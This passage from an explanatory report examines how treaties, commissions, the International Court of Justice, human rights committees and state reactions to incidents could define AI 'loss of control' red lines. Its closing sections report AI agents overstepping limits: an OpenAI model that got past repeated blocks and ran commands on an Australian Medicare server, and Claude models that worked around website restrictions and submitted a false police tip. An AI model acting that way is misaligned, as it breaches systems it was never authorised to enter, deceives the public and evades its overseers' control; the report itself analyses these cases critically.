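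An AI treaty could state in advance that interpretations adopted by vote bind every party, as the Montreal Protocol does for changes to its production limits. Without such a clause, a majority could define "loss of control" and the country with the most advanced models would remain free to reject the definition.

### When one side stops attending

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, had a Bilateral Consultative Commission. The two sides could use it to agree on changes to the treaty's detailed protocol without a formal amendment, provided the changes did not affect substantive rights or obligations. An AI treaty could sensibly allow the same kind of changes to test procedures and log formats.

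The commission did not settle Russia's complaint, first made in 2018, that it could not confirm the United States had properly converted some submarine launchers and bombers so that they no longer counted under the treaty. The commission last met in October 2021. Russia postponed the session planned for late 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which ended the commission, the warhead limits and the inspection system that Russia had already stopped applying.

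A two-member commission stops working as soon as one member stays away. A member is most likely to stay away when relations are bad, which is also when an ambiguous AI incident would be particularly dangerous.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced the closest thing so far to a commission for advanced AI. The White House said the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and would create a communication channel for "SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' versions, and the Chinese one is almost identical but uses "AI".

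The White House said the U.S. and China had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Days later Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with the new term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. If the two governments agreed on a red line for "super intelligence", one could apply it to an ordinary agent that ignored a stop command, while the other could say that no superintelligent system yet existed.

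The public statements give neither the dialogue nor the channel a mandate to settle definitions, and the two sides can exchange views without agreeing on anything. The channel should at least need a definition of "incident", but Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

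The planned agenda is more promising. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Officials would almost certainly have to discuss what their terms mean if they spent long on either subject. But they have no agreed prohibition to interpret, and the September announcements look like parallel political statements rather than a treaty. Any shared definition would therefore probably carry political weight but no legal force under Article 31.

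Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically.

Bessent gave the fullest account of what Trump and Xi had agreed about military AI, but he described it in at least three ways in one interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a program that chooses routes for supply trucks. He then said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which leaves out minor ones. Finally, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".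 Under that wording, an officer could approve the launch of an operation and then leave AI to choose every target.

Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, by late November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

In September, a Fudan University scholar named Jiang urged the United States and China to define "meaningful human control" together, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). He warned that they could otherwise use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy.

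*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) favours more modest talks, in which delegations of senior officials and technical experts would exchange technical practices without negotiating. This would avoid an early fight over binding limits, and engineers could compare ways of testing a stop command, but someone with authority would still have to accept the result. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Dialogue* argues that leaders' support will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. The News International reports that Washington has no single arms-control office for AI, so it may be unclear who could approve a definition for the United States.

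The two governments could start by defining what each must report. They might agree to send an alert within an hour if an AI agent enters a computer network in the other country and keeps operating after its developer has tried to stop it. States should find this easier to accept than a definition of a violation, because a government can send an alert without admitting that anyone broke the law. The reports would also give both sides real cases to use when they draft a red line later.

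The two governments could publish the definition and keep the details of each incident confidential, which would protect military and commercial secrets without leaving developers to guess what the definition covers. Deadlock is harder to fix because a commission with two members cannot break a tie by voting. The governments could agree to report any disputed type of incident until they settle whether it qualifies. That would produce some unnecessary alerts, but neither side could avoid reporting a new kind of incident just by refusing to define it.

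## Interpretation without a dispute: advisory opinions and general comments

The UN General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice, the UN's main judicial body, what the law already requires. A single government cannot block that request, though it can block a definition in a commission that works by consensus. The Court replies with an advisory opinion, which answers a legal question without deciding a case between parties. Committees of human rights experts also publish general comments, in which they interpret the treaties they monitor. Neither the Court nor the committees have to wait for someone to break a rule before interpreting it, so both could explain what a red line means while AI developers still have time to comply.

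### How a question reaches the Court

Article 96 of the UN Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Chapter XIV*, lets the General Assembly or the Security Council ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on "any legal question". Other UN organs and specialised agencies need the Assembly's authorisation and may ask only about matters within the scope of their activities. A president of the Court once counted 21 bodies with the power to ask. States do not have this power. *Lawmaking through advisory opinions* explains that it is limited to bodies that cannot be parties to an ordinary case, so that advisory opinions do not become a substitute for lawsuits.

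The International Court of Justice's *Request for Advisory Opinion* (2023) sets out the steps:

1. The requesting body sends the Court its question, along with documents that may help to answer it.
2. The Court notifies all states entitled to appear before it. It decides which states and international organisations are likely to have useful information and sets deadlines for them.
3. They file written statements. The Court may let those who filed comment on one another's statements.
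4. The Court can hold hearings, normally in public. Invited states may speak even if they filed nothing.
5. The judges deliberate and deliver the opinion in open court.

International campaign groups may send statements, but these do not become part of the case file. The Court puts them in a designated place in its building, where governments can read and cite them. Companies have no role of their own. This is awkward for AI because developers hold most of the evidence about how their models behave. A developer's test results would probably reach the judges only if a government or an international organisation chose to submit them.

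The procedure is also slow. The Court took nearly 19 months to answer a question about nuclear weapons that the Assembly had marked as urgent, and almost 28 months to answer one about climate change. The Court's answers do not bind anyone, including the body that asked, but they matter because governments and other courts treat them as authoritative statements of the law.

### Two requests about nuclear weapons

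In May 1993, the World Health Organization (WHO) asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its legal obligations, given the effects on health and the environment. On 8 July 1996, the International Court of Justice (1996) refused to answer, by eleven votes to three. The judges agreed that the question was legal but held that it fell outside the WHO's area of responsibility. The WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but those effects are the same whether or not using the weapons is legal. Questions about force and armaments belong to the UN itself.

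An agency that asked about an AI red line could fail for the same reason. UNESCO might have a fair claim to ask about mass surveillance, since its members backed a prohibition in 2021, but it would have little basis for asking about AI control of nuclear weapons. The General Assembly is the safer choice because the Charter lets it discuss almost anything.

The Assembly had sent its own question in December 1994, asking whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) records that the United States and several allies objected that the question was vague and abstract and that an answer might harm disarmament talks. The judges replied that they could answer any legal question, "abstract or otherwise". They could not know who was right about the talks,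 and they would not consider how states had voted on the request. They agreed to answer by thirteen votes to one, which shows that a powerful state can argue against a request but cannot veto it.

The Court found unanimously that no rule specifically authorises nuclear weapons, and by eleven votes to three that no rule comprehensively bans them. It also held unanimously that any use must comply with the law of armed conflict. The judges split seven to seven on whether using nuclear weapons would break that law, and the President's casting vote carried the finding that it "generally" would, but that the Court could not say whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

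The judges gave legal and factual reasons for stopping there. States have a right to defend themselves, and many had relied on nuclear deterrence for decades. The governments that defended limited nuclear strikes had not explained when one would be justified or shown that it would not escalate. But the Court lacked the evidence to conclude that every use would be unlawful.

The 1996 opinion is a discouraging precedent for red lines because the Court could not decide on the exception. Suppose a government built an AI system to launch a nuclear counterattack after an enemy had killed its leaders. The government would argue that its survival was at stake, and it could cite the opinion to show that the law was unsettled.

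The Court was clearer about disarmament, holding unanimously that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament and bring them to a conclusion. But even a unanimous advisory opinion may be hard to enforce. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued nuclear-armed states for failing to meet this obligation. The cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, but in 2016 the Court dismissed all three because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them.

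### The climate opinion and its afterlife

In March 2023, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and what legal consequences follow when they cause significant harm. The proceedings drew record participation, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025). The American Society of International Law (ASIL) noted that the Court's answer was only its fifth unanimous advisory opinion in nearly 80 years.

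The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) states that the climate treaties bind their parties and that all states also have a duty under customary law, which arises from states' accepted practice, to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment. A state that breaches these obligations may have to stop, promise not to repeat the breach and compensate the states it has injured. The Court did not name any state in breach, and said that each case would require proof of the link between a state's conduct and particular damage.

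Papadaki's *In a general manner* attributes much of this generality to how the judges read the question. They took it to cover all states and every activity that emits greenhouse gases, with no fixed period. That moved the analysis away from the countries that had done or suffered the most harm. Judge Yusuf objected that the Court had rewritten the question, and called the result a "scholarly dissertation". Two other judges compared it to the oracle at Delphi. Papadaki is more favourable, because other bodies have found the general wording useful. The International Law Commission has already drawn on the opinion in its work on reparations and due diligence.

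On 20 May 2026, the General Assembly followed up with a resolution urging states to meet the obligations the Court had identified. The draft resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026), had sponsors as varied as Tuvalu, Singapore, South Korea and Ukraine. It passed by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, according to allAfrica's *General Assembly Backs Historic World Court Climate Crisis Ruling* (2026). The United States, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Saudi Arabia and Yemen voted against it. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, reported that one speaker accused the Court of overreaching into state sovereignty.

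Some island states may lose all their land to the rising sea, and the Assembly went further than the Court on whether they would still be states. The Court had written a single cautious sentence on the question, saying that the disappearance of one element of statehood "would not necessarily entail" the loss of statehood. Less than ten months later, the Assembly affirmed "the continuity of statehood in the face of sea level rise". Green (2026), in *The Power of 'Constructive Misreading'*, observes that this greatly exceeded the Court's conclusion.

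The same could happen with AI. If the Court wrote one vague sentence about human control, a majority in the Assembly could restate it as a firm prohibition. The restatement would not be binding either, and states that voted against it would say the judges never adopted it, but it might still become the version people quote.

### A draft question about losing control

There is no public sign that any state or UN body has proposed asking the Court about AI red lines. The Assembly has used the Court to get around political deadlock before. United Nations University's *Referral of questions of international law to the ICJ* gives the example of 2008, when the Assembly asked about Kosovo's declaration of independence because the Security Council could not agree. Interest among international lawyers is growing. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup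 Call*, argue that warnings from technology company leaders demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh is a former legal adviser to the US State Department.

A request modelled on the climate question might read:

> What obligations do states have under international law to prevent the loss of meaningful human control over AI systems developed or operated within their jurisdiction, and what are the legal consequences if such a loss causes significant harm in another state?

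The question's abstractness would not stop the Court from answering it, but the answer could be just as abstract. In 1996 the judges said they did not need to write "scenarios" or study different types of nuclear weapon. They could similarly tell states to take reasonable care over AI without considering specific cases, such as an agent that keeps running for ten minutes after a stop command.

The lack of settled facts would cause more difficulty. In the climate case, the judges relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports all the participants accepted as the best available science. The panel had been publishing since 1990, and governments review its summaries line by line. The UN created a scientific panel on AI only in 2025, and researchers still disagree about how likely a serious loss of control is. The Assembly could avoid some of this difficulty by putting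 the facts into the question. For example, it could ask what a state must do when a developer's own tests show that an agent sometimes ignores stop commands, so that the judges would not need to decide how often real agents do so.

The law is the weakest part, because the Court says that it "states the existing law and does not legislate", and there is no general treaty on AI red lines for it to state. In the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), member states affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. This helps answer the claim that the technology is too new for existing rules to apply, an argument the Court also rejected for nuclear weapons, but it doesn't settle what those rules require.

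The judges would probably start from the duty to prevent harm. The climate opinion concerned harm to the environment, and a state with a large AI industry would argue that the duty covers only that kind of harm. The other side could cite the 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, in which the Court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. The requirement of knowledge could be a serious obstacle if the government had never seen the developer's tests.

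If the Court accepted a duty of due diligence for AI, it could borrow the factors it listed for climate change, which include assessing risks, following international standards, taking account of scientific information and notifying other states. A government that let a developer release a powerful agent without any testing would then struggle to defend its conduct. But the Court would be unlikely to set precise technical limits, such as how many seconds an agent may take to stop.

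Asking the Court could also backfire. The judges might find, as they did for nuclear weapons, that no comprehensive prohibition exists, and opponents of a red line would quote that authoritative finding in any later negotiations. A narrower question would be safer. The Assembly could ask whether due diligence requires states to ensure that operators can stop any AI agent able to act on computer networks in other countries. The Court could answer yes or no, and a no would do less damage.

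### How a committee writes a general comment

Human rights committees can interpret their treaties without waiting for a request. The best known is the Human Rights Committee, whose 18 independent experts monitor compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The states that have joined the Covenant elect the experts but do not instruct them. Article 40 of the Covenant allows the Committee to send these states "general comments".

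The Committee chooses a subject and asks one or more members to prepare a draft, often after a public discussion. The members go through the draft paragraph by paragraph, publish it and invite comments from governments, campaigners, academics and anyone else interested. They then revise it in a second reading and adopt it, normally by consensus. An AI developer could comment directly, so it would have better access to the Committee than to the Court.

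The Committee then uses the comment when it questions governments about their human rights records and decides complaints from individuals. Lawyers cite general comments in national courts, and judges sometimes follow them.

The Committee adopted General Comment 36, on the right to life, in October 2018, more than three years after the public discussion in July 2015. Article 6 of the Covenant, under which nobody may be "arbitrarily deprived" of life, does not mention weapons, but the Committee addressed autonomous weapons that lack "human compassion and judgment". It concluded that states should not develop or operate such weapons unless it has been established that their use complies with the right to life and other international law.

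This resembles the burden of proof in the Beijing statement, but the Committee did not define the weapons, say who must show that one is lawful, or say what evidence would be enough. Still, it published its position eight years before the governments in Geneva agreed to start developing rules. Those governments went on treating the question as open, which suggests the comment had little effect on the states that mattered most.

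The Committee was bolder about nuclear weapons. In 1996 the Court had said that the law of armed conflict determines whether a wartime killing is arbitrary, and it had not decided whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence. The Committee declared the threat or use of nuclear weapons incompatible with respect for the right to life, with no exception for a state's survival. Independent experts can draw an absolute line more easily than evenly divided judges or governments that own the weapons. But the nuclear powers have kept their weapons and their policies of deterrence.

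### When governments reject the reading

The United States and Britain had challenged the Committee's authority long before that. States joining a treaty often enter reservations, which exclude or change the effect of particular clauses. When the United States joined the Covenant in 1992, it reserved the right to execute people for crimes they committed before the age of 18. In General Comment 24 (1994), the Committee claimed the role of deciding whether a reservation was compatible with the Covenant. It added that a state whose reservation was invalid would normally be bound by the whole treaty, without the reservation.

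The American government replied in 1995 that the Covenant gives the Committee no power to issue binding interpretations. It also said that its reservations were an essential part of its consent, so nobody could remove them and hold it to the rest of the Covenant. Britain accepted that the Committee had to form a view on reservations to do its work, but said this view was not binding. It too denied that a state could be held to a clause it had expressly refused.

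The objection is strong because a state that agrees to a treaty on certain conditions has not agreed to it without them. But if each government alone judges its own reservations, it can accept a prohibition in public and cancel it through a reservation. In 2011 the International Law Commission proposed a compromise, under which a state is presumed to remain bound without its invalid reservation unless it has shown that it intended otherwise. The Committee's reading gained this partial support after 17 years, which is far too slow for AI.

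An AI treaty could avoid this dispute by forbidding reservations to its red lines, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its main articles. It would also need to specify how much weight its expert committee's interpretations carry. The Covenant does not specify this, so the Court had to decide.

The Court first did so in 2010, in a case Guinea brought against the Democratic Republic of the Congo over the arrest and expulsion of a businessman, Ahmadou Sadio Diallo. The judges said they were not obliged to follow the Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the Covenant but should give it "great weight", because states had set up the Committee specifically to supervise the treaty. They wanted international law to be clear and consistent, for individuals as well as for states. The Committee's reading supported the conclusion the Court had already reached, so giving it weight did not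 change the outcome.

In June 2017, the United Arab Emirates ordered Qataris to leave the country, and Qatar complained that this was racial discrimination. The convention against racial discrimination covers distinctions based on "national or ethnic origin". The committee that monitors it had advised in 2004 that treating people differently because of their citizenship can also amount to discrimination. In 2021, the Court said it had carefully considered the committee's position, but rejected it by applying the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation. It reasoned that people have their national origin from birth, while their nationality can change. By eleven votes to six, the Court held that it had no jurisdiction over Qatar's claim.

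The disagreement matters in practice for AI. Suppose a border agency uses an AI system that turns travellers away solely because of the passports they hold. On the committee's reading this may be racial discrimination, but on the Court's reading the convention does not cover it. A company that had followed the committee's advice since 2004 would have been more careful than the Court later required, which is tolerable. It would be worse if a committee said that a ten-minute overrun was acceptable and a court later disagreed, because companies that had trusted the committee would already have crossed the line.

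A committee's interpretation also does not become law because governments stay silent. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a state's silence should not be presumed to mean that it accepts an expert committee's interpretation.

### Expert statements without a mandate

Lawyers can also publish an interpretation without a treaty authorising them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a group that included Koh formed the Oxford Process, which sets out how existing international law applies to cyber operations. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* reports that more than 100 leading specialists signed each of its statements and that the group plans to address AI. According to Koh, official groups working on such norms had reached a stalemate, so the lawyers decided to do the work themselves.

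Groups of experts can move much faster than a court. On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the American presidential election, more than 70 lawyers, diplomats, industry representatives and computer scientists met to discuss foreign cyber operations against elections. Just Security, an online law journal, published the resulting statement. It sets out a short list of protections on which the signatories agreed, such as a state's duty not to conduct operations that disrupt another country's voting, and does not try to cover all the relevant law.

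Koh argues that governments tend to accept legal norms when experts state them firmly, because "you can't beat something with nothing". He helped write the group's statements, and he reports that the UN has quoted its work. This is evidence that officials read the statements, but it does not show that any state changed its conduct. The method also works best on points that are already fairly clear. Signatories who agree that hackers must not alter vote counts may disagree about when a person has lost control of an AI agent, and a short consensus list could leave that question out.

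### The ten-minute case, decided beforehand

All these bodies could have answered some of the adjudicator's questions about the ten-minute overrun before it happened, such as whether a breach requires harm and who is responsible. They could also have considered an agent that hands its task to another company's agent, if someone had thought to ask about it.

But they could not find out whether the agent had received the stop command or why it carried on, because those facts would not yet exist. They would also struggle to choose a time limit, since a judge cannot derive thirty seconds from the word "meaningful". An expert committee could recommend a limit after consulting engineers, and a treaty commission could then make it binding.

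States can give an advisory opinion more force by agreeing in advance to accept it. Under a 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities, the UN and a member state that disagree about the convention can obtain an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, which both must accept as "decisive". An AI treaty could contain a similar clause for disagreements about its red lines. The treaty's oversight body could ask the Court directly only if it qualified under Article 96 of the UN Charter and the General Assembly authorised it. Otherwise it would have to persuade the Assembly to ask on its behalf.

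Even a non-binding interpretation could help give operators fair notice. If a committee had already said that handing a task to another agent counts as losing control, an operator whose agent did so would find it harder to claim surprise. The operator would have a better defence if its own government had formally rejected the committee's interpretation, as the United States and Britain did with General Comment 24.

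## Incidents and the growth of customary law

Governments can also establish what a red line means by how they respond to incidents, without a treaty, court or committee. Their responses can become customary international law, which binds even states that never signed anything, so it could apply to countries that refuse to negotiate about AI. The drawback is that nobody drafts customary law, so its content depends on which incidents occur and what a few officials say about them.

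### Practice and acceptance

Under the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), a lawyer who asserts a customary rule must prove two elements, each with its own evidence. The first is a general practice, meaning conduct by states that is widespread, representative and consistent. The second is acceptance of that practice as law (*opinio juris*), meaning that states follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation rather than from habit or courtesy.

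Practice includes what governments say and do, and sometimes their inaction. A state's failure to react over time can show that it accepts a practice as law, but only if it was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. The Commission sets no minimum period, although its commentary rejects "instant custom". The commentary also gives weight to the states most involved in an activity, which for advanced AI would mainly mean the United States and China. What companies do does not count as practice, though it can help explain how states responded.

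A customary prohibition is harder to prove than a permission because, when states refrain from doing something, an observer cannot easily tell whether they think the law forbids it or just see no advantage in it. The International Court of Justice faced this problem in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. No state had used one since 1945, but states disagreed so deeply about the reason that the judges could not treat their restraint as proof of a ban. A customary red line against AI control of nuclear launches would face the same objection, even if every nuclear power kept people in charge of launches for fifty years.

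An incident can supply the missing evidence because it pushes governments to explain themselves. Once the facts become public, the injured state protests or stays silent, and the accused state denies, excuses or defends the act. Other governments repeat one side's description, and years later lawyers cite the exchange to show what states believed. Excuses are especially useful evidence. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the Court reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to an exception. A government that says its agent entered a foreign network by accident has partly conceded that it may not send one in deliberately.

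In *International Incidents* (1984), the American legal scholar W. Michael Reisman argued that lawyers who study only texts and judgments can miss the norms that states really hold, which show in how officials react to a clash. He defined an incident as an open conflict that other important actors recognise as one, that ends without a court ruling, and whose ending indicates what behaviour the people in power will accept. On this view, a formal prohibition is a poor guide to the law if nobody defends it when someone breaks it.

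The approach had critics from the start. Derek Bowett, a British international lawyer, asked in the title of a 1987 article whether it was a "New Genre or New Delusion". One difficulty is that governments react for many reasons, and a state may overlook an ally's misconduct because it needs the ally. Reisman's method is probably better at showing which prohibitions have no force in practice than at finding new ones.

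### A satellite nobody protested

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 on 4 October 1957, states could refuse foreign aircraft entry to their airspace, but they had not agreed how far up that right extended. The satellite passed over many countries without permission, and none of them protested. The United States had reason not to object, since it was planning spy satellites that would need to fly over the Soviet Union. Four days after the launch, the deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, told President Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally" by establishing freedom of space.

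Other bodies then turned this lack of protest into a rule. A UN committee suggested in 1959 that states might already have begun to recognise space as free for everyone to explore and use. The General Assembly endorsed the principle in 1961, and the Outer Space Treaty made it binding on its parties in 1967. In a 1969 dissenting opinion about the North Sea seabed, Manfred Lachs, a judge of the International Court of Justice, cited the lack of protest as evidence that custom can form quickly.

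Sputnik helped establish that satellites may pass over other countries, but it left other questions open. The Soviet Union argued until 1963 that satellites must not be used for spying, and states still have not agreed where airspace ends and space begins.

### Radioactive debris and a payment without reasons

On 24 January 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. The 1972 Liability Convention already required a state that launches a space object to pay for damage the object does on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. But the Convention defines damage as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property, and Canada's main loss was the cost of finding and removing the debris.

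Canada spent nearly C$14 million on the clean-up and claimed about C$6 million. It based its claim on the Convention and, separately, on general principles of international law, and said the satellite's intrusion had violated its sovereignty. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement". The agreement did not mention the Convention and contained no admission of liability. Lawyers can therefore read the payment either as evidence that a launching state owes the cost of a clean-up or as a gesture of goodwill.

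Canada had done almost everything an injured state can do to establish a rule. It had collected the evidence itself, identified the state responsible and stated its legal grounds, but it obtained only money, not a definition. The General Assembly filled part of the gap only in 1992, with non-binding principles on nuclear power in space, under which compensation should include the cost of search and clean-up.

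### Blame without a rule

NotPetya was malware that spread from an update to Ukrainian accounting software on 27 June 2017. It destroyed data at companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, and an American official later put the damage at about $10 billion. In February 2018, Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military, and several allies joined them. Russia denied responsibility.

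The British statement said the attack showed disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty, and the White House called it reckless and indiscriminate, but neither government said which rule of international law Russia had broken. A month later Britain called the Salisbury poisoning an unlawful use of force, so it was willing to accuse Russia of breaking international law when it thought it had a case.

The British Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, gave a likely explanation that May when he said that Britain did not believe current international law specifically prohibited violating another state's sovereignty in cyberspace, beyond the existing ban on intervention in its affairs. France took a much broader view of sovereignty in 2019. Governments that break into foreign networks themselves have good reason to leave the rules vague, and *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany's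 study of eleven cyber operations, found that states mostly kept to a policy of silence and ambiguity.

### What makes an incident count

These cases suggest that an incident is most likely to settle a definition when the facts are clear, a state is responsible for the act, an affected government says which rule applies, and many other governments respond. Sputnik is a partial exception because nobody made a legal claim in 1957. Silence was enough because anyone with a suitable radio could hear the satellite, and the only two countries close to launching one wanted the same result.

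Silence in that case also suggested that the conduct was permitted, but silence cannot create a prohibition in the same way. If governments say nothing after an AI agent breaks into a foreign network, their silence is some evidence that the law allows such break-ins. A customary red line therefore requires governments to object in legal terms.

| Incident | Facts | State answerable | Legal claim by the injured state | Reaction of other states | What followed |
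|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | Clear | Soviet Union | None | General acquiescence | Free passage in orbit |
| Cosmos 954, 1978 | Clear | Soviet Union | Treaty, general principles and sovereignty | UN work on nuclear power in space | Payment, with its legal basis left open |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Disputed by Russia | Russia, according to several states | No specific rule named in the main statements | Joint blame | Little agreement on the law |
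| Medicare portal, 2026 | Fairly clear | None established | None apparent | Little apparent legal reaction | Plans for Australian legislation |
| Anthropic's website incidents, 2026 | Mostly from the company | None established | None apparent | Australia called them comparable | Changes at the company |

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's researchers asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The model tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings and created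 a small test file.

OpenAI was the first to describe the event. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public and reported a "security vulnerability". The portal did have one, but this is how a researcher would report a flaw in someone else's software, and it draws attention to the server rather than to the agent that broke into it.

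The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the same facts very differently. At a press conference in New York on 24 September, he said that an AI agent had "infiltrated" a government website after meeting repeated blocks and finding a way around them (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern". He also objected to the company's delay in telling the government and its use of a public mailbox. OpenAI later apologised and set up an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

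Other official statements were milder. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the breach "utterly unacceptable" but its impact "relatively minor". The agent had accessed aggregated statistics but no medical records. Marles added that the system "has not been in any way compromised", which is hard to reconcile with Albanese's account that the agent had written files to an internal server. Governments have good reasons to reassure the public after a breach, but a lawyer could later cite Marles's statement to argue that such an intrusion was trivial.

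No Australian official appears to have said publicly that the breach violated international law. Albanese had a good opportunity to do so the next day, when he addressed the UN General Assembly. The Queenslander's *‘Only do it together’* (2026) reports that he called the hack unacceptable and connected it with Australia's own standards for AI. Global Issues' *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law* (2026) reports that he also promised in the speech that Australia would uphold "the sovereignty of all States" if it won a seat on the Security Council. Neither article reports him saying that an AI agent had violated Australian sovereignty.

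He may have had sound legal reasons for not doing so. OpenAI is a private company, and a company's conduct generally counts as its government's only if the government instructed, directed or controlled it. The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, but no comparable treaty covers AI. To accuse the United States, Australia would probably have had to argue that the US government failed to take reasonable care, and there is no public sign that American officials knew about the agent in June. Australia would also have been accusing its closest ally. And a rule that any unauthorised entry into a foreign government's server violates sovereignty would restrict Australia's own intelligence services.

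The government turned to domestic law instead. It sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, and in November it announced plans for an AI safety regulator with power to penalise companies that fail to report cyber incidents rapidly. A government review had also suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models cause. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

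National legislation may still contribute to custom, since the International Law Commission counts it as state practice. If many countries passed similar laws and treated them as required by international law, a customary duty to control AI agents could eventually emerge. But Australia expects to introduce its legislation only in 2027, and most countries would write such laws for their own reasons, which would be state practice without the acceptance as law that custom also requires.

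### Claude on American websites

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where it was marked as spam. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

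The incidents on American government sites are very weak evidence of customary law. An American company's model acted on American websites, so no foreign government had an injury to protest. The word "minimal" also came from a company, not a government. Anthropic's decision to cut off internet access and OpenAI's pause in training that September may influence other developers, but neither is state practice.

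A government can adopt a company's description, however, and Australia has begun to group these events together. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led after the Medicare breach, refers to later disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic as "comparable incidents". It recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting, within set times, of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". If other countries copied that phrase into their reporting laws, they would be adopting, without negotiation, a category based on a handful of cases from one summer.

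### Can "minor" become a threshold?

International law already places some small incidents below a legal threshold. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice used scale and effects to distinguish an armed attack, which gives a state the right to defend itself by force, from "a mere frontier incident". A similar division could develop for AI. Suppose that in 2028 an AI agent breaks into a foreign tax office and copies its internal manuals. The agent's home state could point out that Australia, the victim of a similar intrusion in 2026, called the effects minor and alleged no violation of international law. It would conclude that an agent crosses a red line only when it takes personal data or causes real damage.

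A lawyer who thinks a red line should forbid agents to get around access controls, whatever harm follows, can also find good support in the Australian statements, because officials used "minor" for the consequences and "unacceptable" for the conduct. In November Albanese said that the direct implications were minor but that this "doesn't mean that it wasn't a serious issue". PM&C likewise considered the incident significant less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness. Still, "unacceptable" is not a legal term, and governments use it for many things that are lawful.

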